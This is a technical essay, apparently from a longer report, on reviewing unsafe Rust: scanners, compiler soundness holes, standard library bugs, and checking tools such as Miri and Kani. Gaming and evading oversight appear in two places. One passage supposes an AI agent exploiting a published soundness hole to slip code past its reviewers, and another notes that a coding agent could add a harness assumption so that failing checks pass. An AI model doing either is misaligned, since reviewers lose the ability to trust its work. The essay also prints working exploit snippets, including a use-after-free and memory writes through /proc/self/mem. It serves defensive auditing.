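Momeu and colleagues also ran several scanners on their two libgit2 bindings, the AI-written one and git2-rs. A dash means they gave no figure.

| | ffimap | cargo-geiger | Cargo Scan | Cargo Scan, macros expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe implementations, AI-written binding | 324 | 266 | 266 | 266 |
| Unsafe functions, AI-written binding | 166 | 156 | – | – |
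| Calls to C, AI-written binding | 592 | – | 523 | 540 |
| Calls to C, git2-rs | 674 | – | 228 | 646 |
| Raw-pointer dereferences, AI-written binding | 443 | – | 55 | – |

Of the 324 implementations, 58 (18%) are missing from the count of 266, and all 58 came from macros in ffibox. Each is a claim that an auditor of the binding has to check, and the agent that called the macro made it without writing `unsafe`. Expanding macros didn't raise Cargo Scan's count, and the researchers don't say why.

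The small gap in unsafe function counts understates how many cargo-geiger missed. It missed 18 that macros had generated, but the gap is smaller because it also counted about eight items that ffimap doesn't treat as function definitions.

In git2-rs, most calls to C go through a macro. Cargo Scan found only a third of them in the source as written, but 96% after macro expansion. Its parser also rejects a piece of newer Rust syntax that the AI-written binding uses heavily, and skips those expressions with a warning. This, rather than macros, probably explains the pointer figures. Cargo Scan can also fail silently when a crate's manifest doesn't state its version number literally, reporting no effects and exiting as if it had succeeded.

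The researchers tested their own scanner on a binding built with their own macros, and in git2-rs all three tools found the same eight unsafe implementations. The 18% is therefore not an estimate for Rust code in general, but the results do show that a low count from a source scanner may only mean that the crate uses macros.

### What can a team do about it?

A team can read the expanded code, which `cargo expand` prints, but there is far more of it to read, and somebody has to repeat the work whenever a macro's crate changes. japaric's report suggests a less laborious method. When he compiled the expanded text as ordinary source code, the compiler reported the two errors it had previously suppressed. A team could likewise compile expanded code under `forbid(unsafe_code)`, although expanded text doesn't always compile, partly because the standard library's macros use features that ordinary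 crates aren't allowed to use.

*Do not hide unsafe code in macros*, a draft guideline for safety-critical Rust, tells authors to leave the unsafe block out of a macro so that each caller has to write one, which makes every use visible. But the calling crates then can't forbid unsafe code, and each caller has to check conditions that the macro's author might have checked once. I think it is better, where possible, to put the unsafe code in an ordinary safe function and have the macro call that. For example, `third!` could call a function that checks the length first, and the unsafe block would stay in the library's module.

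Programmers in the forum thread *Idea* discussed changing Rust so that a macro's unsafe block would no longer cover the caller's expression. This is difficult because some macros, including the kind the guideline recommends, rely on the caller's unsafe block to cover the macro's code.

Checking after expansion adds little computer time, raising Cargo Scan's first run on git2-rs from 69 seconds to about 100. The bigger problem is that expanding a crate runs its procedural macros and build scripts, so an auditor who suspects a crate has to run some of its code to see all of it, preferably on an isolated machine. Momeu and colleagues suspect that Cargo Scan runs build scripts even without expansion. Expanded code also covers only one configuration. A check on Linux misses code compiled only for Windows, which a source scanner would read, so the team has to repeat the check for every platform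 it supports.

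## What if the compiler or the standard library is wrong?

Suppose a team writes a small program with no dependencies, expands every macro and finds no unsafe code. Under partial review, nobody has anything to read. The program's memory safety still depends on four things:

- The type checker has to reject every program that could misuse memory. The part that tracks ownership and references is the borrow checker.
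- The code generator has to produce machine instructions that do what the source code means.
- The standard library has to be sound, although many of its safe functions contain unsafe code.
- The operating system has to behave as documented and keep other programs out of this one's memory.

### A hole in the borrow checker

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests ways of using AI to find logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. Automatic tools often miss these bugs because nothing crashes. For example, a compiler that accepts a program it should reject appears to have worked normally.

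In one test, the researchers asked the AI model Claude to prove informally that safe Rust is type-safe. Any step that Claude could not prove might point to a bug. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Claude found several dozen counterexamples. One of them works roughly like this:

```rust
let mut grid = [[Box::new(7)]];
let kept = &mut grid[0][{ let [row] = grid; drop(row); 0 }];
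println!("{kept}"); // reads freed memory
```

`grid` is an array with one row, and the row contains one `Box`, which holds the number 7 in memory of its own.

1. The second line asks for a reference to an item in row 0. To find out which item, the program runs the code in braces.
2. That code moves the row out of `grid` and drops it, which frees the memory holding the 7. The code's final value, 0, becomes the index.
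3. The program makes `kept` refer to item 0 of row 0, where the address of the freed memory remains.
4. The last line follows that address and reads whatever is there now.

If the programmer had moved the row on an earlier line, the compiler would have rejected the reference. It misses the error here because the borrow checker doesn't connect the move inside the index with the reference being created around it.

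The Rust developers had already dealt with a related bug. In *Built-in indexing doesn't ensure bounds checks stay valid*, matthewjasper showed that a program could evaluate `x[1][{ x = y; 2 }]`, where `y` is a shorter list than `x`. The program checked that `x` had an item 1, replaced `x` with the shorter list, and then read an item that no longer existed. That report is closed, but the version of the bug with the box remained.

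Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked developers who knew the language to check the counterexample. The report reached Rust's issue tracker on 4 August 2026. Contributors traced the flaw to a test build of the compiler from 23 April 2019, when new borrow-checking rules took effect. The issue was still open on 3 December, with a contributor working on a fix. More of Claude's candidates are waiting for a human check, because Carlini does not want to flood the Rust developers with poor reports.

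The method may have worked so well on Rust partly because the rule for a type checker is known in advance. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the study's benchmark of 21 known bugs in four projects, including the database SQLite. Given only the source code, Claude found 8 of the bugs by attempting proofs and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke, Claude found all 21 by attempting proofs and 20 by review.

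Newer models also find more of the bugs. When reviewing source code without being told the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. So researchers will probably find more holes in Rust's compiler soon.

### How many soundness bugs are open?

In *Counterexamples in Safe Rust* (2024), Hassnain and Stanford counted 86 open soundness bugs in Rust's tracker in August 2024. Faisal puts the number at about 178 in December 2026. The tracker contains only reported bugs, so the increase doesn't mean that the compiler has become twice as bad. The flaw in the `grid` example, for instance, existed throughout but could not appear in the tracker until somebody reported it.

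The 86 included bugs outside the type checker, where the compiler accepted a correct program but generated wrong instructions. Such bugs matter because some of Rust's checks happen while the program runs. For example, the safe function `third` relies on a length check that the compiler inserts. If the code generator wrongly removed that check, `third` would be as dangerous as `third_unchecked`. In April 2026 the Rust developers approved a fix for an optimisation that could treat a value as no longer needed when the program still needed it as an index.

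The Rust Project's *Project Zero* is a plan to fix every known soundness bug in the type system, "however obscure". According to the plan, many have stayed open because simple fixes would also make the compiler reject valid programs. Several repairs depend on a new trait solver, the part of the compiler that works out which types implement which traits. The developers plan to finish it in 2026. They will introduce the more disruptive fixes as warnings first, to give people time to change their code. Until a warning becomes an error, the compiler will still accept the unsound program.

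The plan also includes a formal specification of what the trait solver should do, which would give the developers something to check the real compiler against. The RustBelt proof by Jung and colleagues does not provide this because it covers a simplified language.

### Could a program hit one by accident?

In October 2026 jsnell, in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, reported another hole. This example is adapted from one in Owen's *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (2026):

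```rust
struct Keep<T: 'static>(Option<T>);

impl<T: 'static> Drop for Keep<T> {
    fn drop(&mut self) { /* clean-up code */ }
}

fn main() {
    let text = String::from("temporary");
    let mut k = Keep(None);
    k.0 = Some(&text); // the compiler should reject this
}
```

The `'static` requirement means that a `Keep` may not hold a reference to anything temporary. The clean-up code in `drop` relies on this, so it can, for example, copy the contents into a global list. But the compiler fails to check the requirement on the last line of `main`, so `k` ends up with a reference to `text`, which the program soon frees. In jsnell's version, the clean-up code saves the reference in a global list, and the program later prints from that list. The output is different text, probably because the program had reused the freed memory.

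The Rust developers gave the bug high priority but did not call it critical. They said that exploiting it takes "an intentionally malicious Drop implementation", and that a bug nobody had found in 11 years can't be very easy to hit. That is a good argument about ordinary code, because if a common pattern triggered a hole, somebody would probably have noticed within months, so the old holes that remain need strange programs to trigger them. *Project Zero* likewise describes the known type-system bugs as having "rarely if ever affected production systems". *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) treats compiler bugs as the exception to the rule that undefined behaviour in Rust requires the `unsafe` keyword.

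No one appears to have measured how often AI-written code hits such a bug. Agents write a lot of code, which gives them more chances to hit one. They also tend to keep changing rejected code until it compiles. If the original code has a real ownership mistake, most changes will either remove the mistake or fail again, but a change that happened to exploit a bug in the type checker would compile with the mistake still there. But agents learned from code that people wrote and mostly repeat its patterns, and freeing a row while computing an index into it isn't a natural way to fix a compiler error. Accidental cases will probably stay much rarer than mistakes in unsafe code.

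A hostile contributor, or an AI agent trying to get something past its reviewers, could deliberately exploit a soundness hole by copying a published counterexample from the tracker into a file that no reviewer opens. Owen warns that such holes are a real gap for anyone who treats the absence of `unsafe` as proof that code can't touch memory it shouldn't, as partial review does. Anthropic describes its findings as bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense, although the `grid` flaw could introduce errors into code that looks type-safe.

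### Three mistakes in the standard library

Even with a perfect compiler, safe code would depend on unsafe code in the standard library. Oxide (2026) gives the example of `split_at_mut`, a safe function that splits a list into two parts and lets the program change both at once. The borrow checker can't see that the parts don't overlap, so the function checks that the split point lies within the list and then builds the parts with unsafe code. Without that check, a safe program could obtain a part that extended far beyond the list.

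Cook and colleagues describe a project to verify the standard library with proof tools. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory safety bugs in the library. According to Bae's *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (2026), the lab's AI-powered scanner, Hyenas, helped find them, and some of the bugs let a program written entirely in safe Rust cause undefined behaviour. Bae sorts the bugs into three patterns.

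**Trusting code not to panic.** A panic is what happens when `third` gets a list that is too short. The program stops its normal work and cleans up its values on the way out. This is dangerous if it happens while unsafe code has temporarily broken a safety invariant. Suppose a library function inserts a copy of a value into the middle of a list:

1. It moves the later items along by copying their bytes. For a moment, two slots contain the same item, and both appear to own its memory.
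2. It calls `clone` to make the copy that will fill the gap. The type's author wrote `clone`, and it panics.
3. The clean-up code goes through the list and frees the duplicated item twice.

The *memory safety* page of RustSec, a database of Rust vulnerabilities, lists a bug in the crate qwutils, whose `insert_slice_clone` function could clean up a value twice if `clone` panicked. A common defence is to reduce the list's recorded length before calling `clone`. A panic may then leak memory, but it won't cause any value to be cleaned up twice.

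**Trusting a user's trait implementation.** This function collects bytes from a source that reports in advance how many it will supply:

```rust
fn gather(source: impl ExactSizeIterator<Item = u8>) -> Vec<u8> {
    let n = source.len(); // runs code that the caller chose
    let mut list: Vec<u8> = Vec::with_capacity(n);
    for (i, byte) in source.enumerate() {
        unsafe { list.as_mut_ptr().add(i).write(byte) }
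    }
    unsafe { list.set_len(n) }
    list
}
```

`gather` works when the source implements `ExactSizeIterator` correctly, but that trait is safe, so anybody can implement it wrongly without writing `unsafe`. If `len` returns 3 and the source supplies five bytes, `gather` can write the last two outside the storage. If `len` returns 5 and the source supplies three, the list contains two uninitialized items. `gather` could check each write and count the bytes, or it could require an unsafe trait, which would make the implementer responsible for the length.

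An auditor can easily overlook this error because the length is documented as exact. The auditor has to ask whether the unsafe code would remain sound if an implementation returned the wrong length.

The standard library has to trust the operating system to some extent. Suppose the library asks the system to read up to 100 bytes from a network connection into a buffer. The system returns the number of bytes it has written, and the library marks that many as valid. If the system returned 120, because of a bug or a difference between platforms, safe code could then read past the end of the buffer. Checking that the number is no more than 100 would prevent this error. But the library can't check everything the system returns, so its developers have to know which guarantees actually hold on each system.

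Bae considers Rust's unusually strict standard hard to meet but worth keeping. The type system and ownership rules still eliminate whole classes of memory errors, and the bugs that remain are in the unsafe code underneath. In C, `gather` would count as correct and the fault would lie with whoever supplied a wrong length, whereas in Rust the library has a bug even if no existing program supplies one. Kobzol similarly points out that people use public vulnerability counts to argue that Rust isn't really memory-safe, even though the Rust and C communities treat potential memory errors differently.

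### Changing memory by writing to a file

On Linux, a running program can open a special file, `/proc/self/mem`, that represents its own memory. Writing to position 5,000 of the file changes the byte at address 5,000. Hassnain and Stanford use this to overwrite memory from safe code. A shorter version of their function is:

```rust
fn overwrite(address: *const u8, byte: u8) -> std::io::Result<()> {
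    let mut mem = OpenOptions::new().write(true).open("/proc/self/mem")?;
    mem.seek(SeekFrom::Start(address as u64))?;
    mem.write_all(&[byte])
}
```

A crate with `forbid(unsafe_code)` can contain this function, because safe code may hold an address, though not dereference it, and may open and write files. In another example, Hassnain and Stanford write a number past the end of a list and then change the list's stored length. An ordinary bounds-checked read then succeeds at the out-of-bounds index.

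The Rust developers do not regard this as a soundness bug. In June 2022 they added a note to the standard library's documentation explaining that Rust guarantees nothing about what "entities outside the program can do to it". Although the program requests the change, the code that the compiler checks contains only a request to write to a file, and the operating system makes the change.

The main argument for the exclusion is that nobody could define a better boundary. A safe program could also start a debugger and use it to change the program's own memory, as Hassnain and Stanford demonstrate using administrator rights. According to a comment reproduced in the forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, to prevent all such changes Rust would have to mark every function with outside effects as unsafe. Almost every useful program would then be full of unsafe blocks, and reviewers could no longer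 use the keyword to find the few places that need careful reading. Rejecting this one file name wouldn't be enough either, because a program can reach the same file through a link with another name.

A participant in *Proposal to organize bounty for Linux kernel patch*, another forum thread, adds that Rust's safety rules are meant to prevent accidents and were never a sandbox, and that nobody writes to `/proc/self/mem` by accident. This seems right, but it limits what partial review can guarantee. The `unsafe` marking helps against mistakes, but a team needs other protection against a hostile author, such as running the program where it can't open that file.

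A build script can also tamper with compilation. Hassnain and Stanford describe one that installs a wrapper around Rust's build tools. The wrapper changes the source code just before compilation and restores it afterwards, so a developer who inspects the source sees nothing wrong.

The operating system can also fail, even if the Rust program contains no hostile code. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the system, after a component called the eBPF verifier has checked them, much as Rust's type checker checks Rust code. Using the same proof method, Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 soundness bugs in the verifier. An unsafe program that the verifier wrongly accepts may be able to change kernel memory, and from there the memory of any other program on the machine.

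### Is a shared trusted base an advantage?

Defenders of Rust can reply that all Rust programs share the same compiler and standard library, so each flaw there needs fixing only once. If a million C programs each contain their own memory errors, a million teams have to find them, whereas a fix to Rust's borrow checker benefits every program compiled afterwards. A company can also justify spending far more on examining the standard library than on examining any single application, as the work by Microsoft and Anthropic shows.

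The repair doesn't automatically reach existing programs, though. A Rust program normally contains its own compiled copy of the standard library code it uses, so its owners have to rebuild and redistribute the program. A fixed type checker may also reject source code it previously accepted, which somebody then has to rewrite.

One flaw can also affect every Rust program, and as agents write more Rust, more code depends on the compiler and standard library. The danger depends on the kind of flaw. A bug in a rarely used library function harms only the programs that call it. Anyone who writes Rust can exploit a hole in the type checker, but ordinary programs seldom trigger it. The worst case is a bug in a common library function that an attacker can trigger from outside the program, because one exploit would work against many unrelated products.

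Relying on the shared compiler and standard library still seems reasonable when the concern is accidental errors. A C program also depends on a compiler, a library and an operating system, as well as on all of its own code. This reliance is harder to justify for code whose author may be hostile, because an attacker needs only one open hole and the tracker lists many. *Project Zero* warns that if the known type-system bugs stay unfixed, one of them is likely to become the basis of an exploit.

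## What can testing tools and model checkers show about unsafe code?

Besides reading unsafe code, reviewers can run several tools that look for undefined behaviour automatically. The value of an error-free result depends on the tool. Miri checks a single run of the program, while a fuzzer tries many. Pattern-based tools examine all the code, including code that no test reaches, but only for certain mistakes. A model checker can cover every possible input to a function, provided that whoever set up the check didn't exclude any.

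### Miri: one run, checked closely

When a compiled program writes one byte past the end of a list, the error often has no visible effect. Miri exposes such errors by interpreting the program instead of compiling it to machine code. It executes the program one step at a time and records which memory the program holds, which bytes contain a value, and which piece of memory each pointer came from. If a step breaks a rule, Miri stops and reports the line.

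Here is a test for the `bytes` module, in the version that still contains `make_room`:

```rust
#[test]
fn fill() {
    let mut list = Bytes::new(4);
    for b in 0..4 {
        list.push(b);
    }
}
```

Miri finds no bad memory access here, because the test never calls `make_room`. If the programmer adds a call to `make_room` and a fifth `push`, Miri reports the out-of-bounds write. An ordinary run of the longer test would probably pass, since the byte just after such a small piece of storage is usually unused. (By default Miri also complains that the list never gives its memory back, but a setting turns this off.)

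Miri also checks Rust's aliasing rules, which limit how a program may reach the same memory through different pointers:

```rust
let mut n = 1;
let p = &mut n as *mut i32;
let r = unsafe { &mut *p };
unsafe { *p = 2 };
*r = 3; // Miri reports an error here
```

Every access in this code is to live memory of the right size. But `r` is an exclusive reference, so the compiler may assume that nothing else touches `n` until the program has finished with `r`, and optimise accordingly. The write through `p` violates that assumption. Rust's exact aliasing rules are not settled, and Miri implements two competing proposals, so a later decision could mean that code that passes today has undefined behaviour.

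Cook and colleagues credit Miri with finding dozens of bugs in the standard library, whose developers run it in their automated tests. Miri handles generic code and threads, but it doesn't support foreign functions, so it could not have exposed the ssh2 bug.

### Sanitizers and fuzzing

A sanitizer is a compiler option that adds checks to the machine code. AddressSanitizer, the best known, leaves forbidden gaps around each piece of memory, delays the reuse of freed memory, and stops the program if it accesses either. The program runs much faster than in Miri and can call C libraries. AddressSanitizer should therefore be able to catch the ssh2 bug, but only in a test that requests the login methods twice and then uses the first result. It doesn't detect the aliasing error above, because both pointers refer to live memory.

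A fuzzer runs a program on random inputs, records which parts of the code each input reaches, and varies the inputs that reach something new. Most fuzzers give all code equal priority, which wastes effort in Rust, where memory errors are concentrated around unsafe code. Paaßen and colleagues built FourFuzz, which counts only progress towards unsafe code when choosing which inputs to vary. They compared it with the standard Rust version of the AFL++ fuzzer on ten programs, running each for 24 hours and repeating this 30 times. FourFuzz had to track only about 20% of each program's functions. It reached 15% more unsafe locations on average and did significantly better on eight of the ten programs.

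But a fuzzer can reach an unsafe line without finding its bug. FourFuzz chooses functions by tracing which ones call into unsafe code, directly or through other functions, and `make_room` doesn't call anything. The fuzzer might still call `make_room` by chance, but it wouldn't count the call as progress.

### Looking for known patterns

Miri and fuzzers have to run code to find bugs in it, and in 2021 only 2.7% of the crates in the public registry supported fuzzing. *RUDRA* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks code for three error-prone patterns without running it. The tool scanned the whole registry, which then held 43,000 crates, in 6.5 hours and found 264 new memory safety bugs. These led to 112 RustSec advisories, which accounted for just over half of all the memory safety bugs reported to RustSec since 2016.

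Two of the bugs were in the standard library. One affected `String::retain`, which removes every character that a caller-supplied function rejects. Suppose the text is "0è0", where "è" takes up two bytes:

1. The caller's function rejects the first "0", so `retain` has one byte to remove.
2. The function accepts "è", and `retain` copies its two bytes one place to the left. The second byte of "è" now appears twice.
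3. The function panics before `retain` can tidy up. If the program catches the panic, it has a string with half a character in it, which other unsafe code assumes can't exist.

The repair was the usual defence against panics, reducing the recorded length before calling the caller's function.

`retain` is generic, meaning it works with any function the caller chooses. Rudra defines generic code as faulty if any permitted choice of type makes it misbehave. For example, a function that cleans up its argument twice is harmless for a number but frees memory twice for a `Vec`, so a tester who tried only numbers would miss the bug.

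Newer tools look for more kinds of mistakes. In *CULPA*, Chen, Lu and colleagues turned the standard library's safety documentation into 228 machine-checkable rules. A language model drafted the rules in a week, and people then spent a month correcting them. The tool reports an unsafe operation when nothing in the surrounding code appears to guarantee that its requirements are met.

The researchers ran it on 1,000 of the most downloaded crates. It failed on 270 of them, including 92 that only define macros and so had no expanded code to analyse. On the rest it took an average of nine seconds per crate and produced 107 reports. The researchers judged 55 to be real bugs and 23 to be false alarms, and set aside 29 that involved foreign functions. They give the precision as 70.5% (55 of 78), but someone reading all 107 reports would find a real bug in about half.

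False alarms were most common for uninitialised or invalid data, at 14 out of 33 reports. In one false alarm, a function converted a number to text by adding the last digit to the character "0". The result is always valid text, but CULPA's handling of arithmetic is too limited to confirm this. A rule that accepted the pattern would also accept code that added a number up to 99 to the letter "A", which can produce invalid text.

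Chen and colleagues also tested CULPA on 64 known bugs. It found 60, and Rudra found 3. This comparison favors CULPA because they had studied the same 64 bugs when designing it, and the crates' maintainers had already had four years to fix whatever Rudra could find. Their larger comparison, on 119 bugs, adds the 55 that CULPA itself had discovered.

The new bugs are better evidence. *Rusted Types* (Zhuang, Meng and Lyu, 2026) used a different tool to look for type confusion, in which a program treats data of one type as another, and reported 54 previously unknown bugs in the top 1,000 crates. Some of these may be among CULPA's 55. Even so, widely used crates that Rudra had already scanned contained dozens of bugs, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a crate is sound.

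It is possible to detect bugs without false alarms. In *Compositional Bug Detection for Internally Unsafe Libraries*, Carrott, Ayoun and Raad (2025) proved that every error their method reports is real. The method also produces a safe Rust program that triggers each error. Their prototype works only on a small model of Rust, and the guarantee does not cover missed errors, so a report of no errors would not show that a library was sound.

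### How Kani covers every input

Kani, an open-source tool developed at Amazon Web Services, is a model checker. The user writes a proof harness, which resembles a test but leaves the inputs symbolic, so that each stands for all its possible values at once. This harness for the `bytes` module makes five calls and leaves the choice of calls open:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(7)]
fn five_calls() {
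    let mut list = Bytes::new(4);
    for _ in 0..5 {
        if kani::any() {
            list.make_room();
        } else if list.len < list.cap {
            list.push(kani::any());
        }
    }
}
```

The first `kani::any()` is either true or false, and the second is any byte. The harness skips `push` when the list is full, because Kani counts a panic as a failure. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, describe what happens next:

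1. Kani uses the Rust compiler to check the program and translate it into the compiler's intermediate form.
2. It inserts checks. Before the write in `push`, for example, one check requires the address to lie within live memory.
3. It translates the result for CBMC, a bounded model checker that engineers already used on C code.
4. CBMC replaces each loop with repeated copies of its body, up to the bound given by `unwind`. After the last copy it adds a check that the loop has really finished. If the bound is too small, this check fails, and Kani doesn't report success.
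5. CBMC turns the loop-free program into equations, giving a variable a new name each time it changes. The line in `make_room` becomes something like cap₂ = cap₁ + 1.
6. A solver looks for values that make the following formula true:

(all the equations) ∧ (¬check₁ ∨ ¬check₂ ∨ …)

If the solver finds values that make a check fail in a possible run, Kani can turn them into an ordinary test. If the solver shows that no such values exist, every check holds in every run the harness allows.

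For `five_calls`, Kani should report success. None of the 32 possible sequences of calls breaks the list, because overflowing four slots takes five pushes and one call to `make_room`. If the programmer changes the 5 to a 6, there are 64 sequences. Five of them write outside the storage, and Kani should find one. The programmer asked Kani to examine only five calls in the shorter harness, and the check on the loop bound doesn't reveal that this is too few, because the loop does stop after five rounds.

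A better harness would start from a list in any state that satisfies the safety invariant, make one call, and check that the invariant still holds. `make_room` would fail this check immediately. If the check succeeded, the inductive argument described earlier would extend the result to any number of calls. Someone must state the invariant before this harness can be written.

Harnesses also need review because they can contain assumptions. `kani::assume(n < 10)` restricts Kani to values of `n` below 10. If an assumption can never be true, Kani has no runs left to examine, so every check passes. Delmas and colleagues say that people must review assumptions as carefully as the code. This matters especially if a coding agent wrote the harness, since adding an assumption is an easy way to make a failing check pass.

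Checking every input can reveal errors that fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Amazon's networking library s2n-quic has a function that works out how much data fits in a packet. A fuzzer tried 16,777,216 inputs in over ten minutes and found no failures. The model checker Kani found one in 20 seconds, near the size at which the length field grows from one byte to two.

Delmas and colleagues claim that Kani found eleven bugs that testing and fuzzing missed. But their table lists fuzzing among the methods that failed for only three of them, and fuzzing found one of the others in under a minute. The eleven bugs are mostly panics, overflows and logic errors, and none is a memory error. They therefore show that Kani is useful, but not how well it finds undefined behaviour.

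### What Kani doesn't check

| Error | Miri | AddressSanitizer | Kani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside live memory | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Reading uninitialised memory | Yes | No | Optional |
| Invalid values, such as 7 in a `bool` | Yes | No | Optional |
| Broken aliasing rules | Yes | No | No |
| Data races | Yes | No | No |
| Use of a pointer on memory it did not come from | Yes | No | Partly |
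| Memory errors inside a C library | Cannot run it | Yes, if built with the sanitizer | No |

Kani also doesn't detect invalid uses of inline assembly, which is machine code written directly inside a Rust function. The sixth row of the table concerns pointer provenance. Whether a Rust pointer is valid depends on more than its address. If a program computes a pointer to one piece of memory from a pointer to another, using the result can be undefined behaviour even if the address is correct.

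Delmas and colleagues call aliasing violations the main class of undefined behaviour in unsafe Rust, so Kani's inability to check for them is a serious gap. These violations may be less common among reported bugs. Chen and colleagues sorted their 64 known bugs into out-of-bounds access, uninitialised memory, misalignment and null pointers, with no category for aliasing. One possible reason is that breaking an aliasing rule often does no visible harm until a new compiler version optimises the code differently.

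Anyone who skips human review because of a Kani result adds Kani, CBMC and the solver to the trusted base. Nobody has formally verified these tools.

### Function contracts

Checking a loop by copying out its body once for each iteration can take too long. Firecracker, the software that isolates customers' programs on Amazon's servers, has a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 64-bit numbers its loop runs at most 93 times, so a bound of 94 copies is enough in principle, but Kani had not finished after an hour.

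Kani can instead verify a function contract, which states what must be true before the call and what will be true after it. Kani creates arbitrary inputs, assumes the first condition, runs the function, and checks the second. It also checks that the function changed only the memory it may change. When Kani later examines a caller, it can use the contract in place of the function's code, checking that the caller meets the first condition and then assuming the second.

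A programmer can also write a contract for a loop, stating a fact that should hold on every iteration. Kani shows that the fact holds at the start and that one more iteration preserves it. With contracts for both the divisor function and its loop, Kani completed all 202 checks on the function in 0.54 seconds.

The verified contract guarantees only that the result is greater than zero. The developers wanted to prove that the result divides both inputs, but the solver couldn't complete that proof. A function that always returned 1 would satisfy the weaker contract. That contract may be enough for a caller that only needs to avoid dividing by zero, but a reviewer who sees "verified" has to read the contract to find out what Kani verified.

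### Generating harnesses automatically

Writing harnesses by hand is slow. Autoharness, part of Kani, generates one for each function by making every argument symbolic. It can't do this for many types, including references and raw pointers, so it would probably skip both `push` and `make_room`.

*HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to convert existing tests into harnesses. The tool keeps the calls that a test makes and replaces its fixed values with symbolic ones. It extracted 294 ways of using the code from 494 tests in nine projects, and for each one it produced a harness that compiled, in 145 seconds on average. Autoharness succeeded in 41% of the same cases. The new harnesses exposed six memory safety bugs, five of which now have fixes.

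Without checks, the model sometimes invented types or functions to make a harness compile, so the tool looks for these and has the model remove them. A harness built this way also repeats the test's sequence of calls, so it will not call `make_room` if no test does.

### The standard library campaign

Cook and colleagues report the largest use of these methods so far. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation opened a contest to verify Rust's standard library, with cash rewards for set tasks. At least 21 outside contributors took part. Over the first fifteen months, people wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand. They also wrote more than 50 proofs, including one for the library's linked list, in VeriFast, a tool for full proofs.

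The library has 33,955 functions by the campaign's count, about 7,500 of them unsafe, and by October 2025 the number of hand-written contracts had stopped growing. The Kani team built Autoharness in response. It generated 16,748 harnesses, of which Kani verified 11,970:

| Kind of function | Harnesses generated | Verified | Verified against a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe functions | 4,645 | 806 | 184 |
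| Safe functions containing unsafe code | 1,126 | 970 | 44 |
| Other safe functions | 10,977 | 10,194 | 67 |
| Total | 16,748 | 11,970 | 295 |

Autoharness skipped the other 17,207 functions. Of these, 9,635 were generic and 3,826 took arguments it couldn't make symbolic. Another 3,246 belonged to Kani's own implementation, so the total of 33,955 seems to include functions that aren't part of the library.

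All the tools now run on every proposed change to the campaign's copy of the library. Kani's part takes 69 minutes, a modest amount of computer time.

### Why the 11,970 results are not equal

About 85% of the verified functions are ordinary safe functions. Kani follows their calls into any unsafe code they reach, so the results also provide some evidence about that code, though only for the inputs these functions pass to it. A reviewer following the partial-review scheme would not have read most of these safe functions.

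The results for the 970 safe functions that contain unsafe code are more useful to a reviewer, because Kani showed that no arguments to these functions can cause the kinds of undefined behaviour it checks for. But the library has about 3,000 such functions, so about two-thirds remain unverified. Kani also didn't check whether functions preserve safety invariants, such as the rule that a `Vec`'s length never exceeds its capacity. A function like `make_room` causes no undefined behaviour while it runs, so it could pass.

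The 622 unsafe functions that passed without a contract are the hardest to interpret, because an unsafe function normally needs its caller to meet some condition and these passed with none. Some may be harmless, some may be dangerous only in ways that Kani can't detect, and others may cause harm later, as `set_len` can. Cook and colleagues treat all 622 as candidates for further examination rather than finished proofs.

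The strongest results are those against contracts. Cook and colleagues count 989 functions by adding 694 hand-written harnesses to the 295 automatic results. One function can have several harnesses, so the actual number may be lower. Even 989 is under 3% of the campaign's total.

Of the 4,778 harnesses that failed, 3,839 were for unsafe functions. Many probably failed because Kani tried inputs that the function's documentation forbids. Others timed out or used features that Kani doesn't support. When a failure seemed to come from a missing condition, the team classified it as "needs contract" rather than as a bug. That is sensible when there are thousands of failures, but some of the failures classified this way could be real bugs. The team has tried using a language model to turn safety comments into contracts, but people still need to review the results.

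### Why did FORGE Lab find bugs that the campaign didn't?

The campaign found no previously unknown memory safety vulnerabilities, but it found smaller problems, including missing `unsafe` marks, incorrect safety comments and wrong results from some SIMD operations, which process several numbers at once. *Formally Specifying and Testing the Rust Standard Library* (Bhargavan, Buyse and Mishra, 2025) also describes using formal specifications to find and fix bugs in Rust's SIMD libraries.

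Cook and colleagues take the lack of new vulnerabilities as a sign that Miri and the standard library's other tests work well. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) calls it "a genuine, if quiet, endorsement" of them. In November 2026, after that article was written, Bae reported the bugs FORGE Lab had found in the same library.

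The three patterns behind those bugs match gaps in the campaign:

- **Panics.** Kani reports a panic as a failure, and its guarantee covers only runs that finish without one. A double release during the clean-up after a panic would fall outside it.
- **Wrong trait implementations.** A function that accepts any implementation of a trait is normally generic, and Autoharness skipped generic functions.
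- **The operating system.** Kani can't follow a call into the operating system. The user has to replace it with a simplified stand-in, and if the stand-in always behaves correctly, Kani won't find a bug that depends on the real system misbehaving.

The `String::retain` bug from 2021 supports this explanation. It was triggered by a panic inside a function supplied by the caller. Autoharness would have skipped `retain` because it is generic. Bae, who also led the work on Rudra, had already shown that the library could contain bugs where the automatic harnesses would later miss them.

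This makes it likely, but not certain, that the campaign could not have reached most of FORGE Lab's bugs. The pattern doesn't identify individual functions, and hand-written harnesses covered some generic code for particular types. Some of the bugs could also be newer than the campaign's results, which run to March 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of each buggy function with the campaign's verified, failed and skipped functions. A bug in a verified function would be much more worrying than one in a skipped function, because it would mean that a check had missed the error or had never covered it.

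FORGE Lab's results weaken the optimistic reading of the campaign. Miri and the library's tests had also missed these bugs, so the lack of discoveries probably reflects which functions the tools could handle more than how few bugs were left. A team that relies on such a campaign should ask for lists of both the verified and the skipped functions, and have reviewers start with the skipped ones that contain unsafe code.

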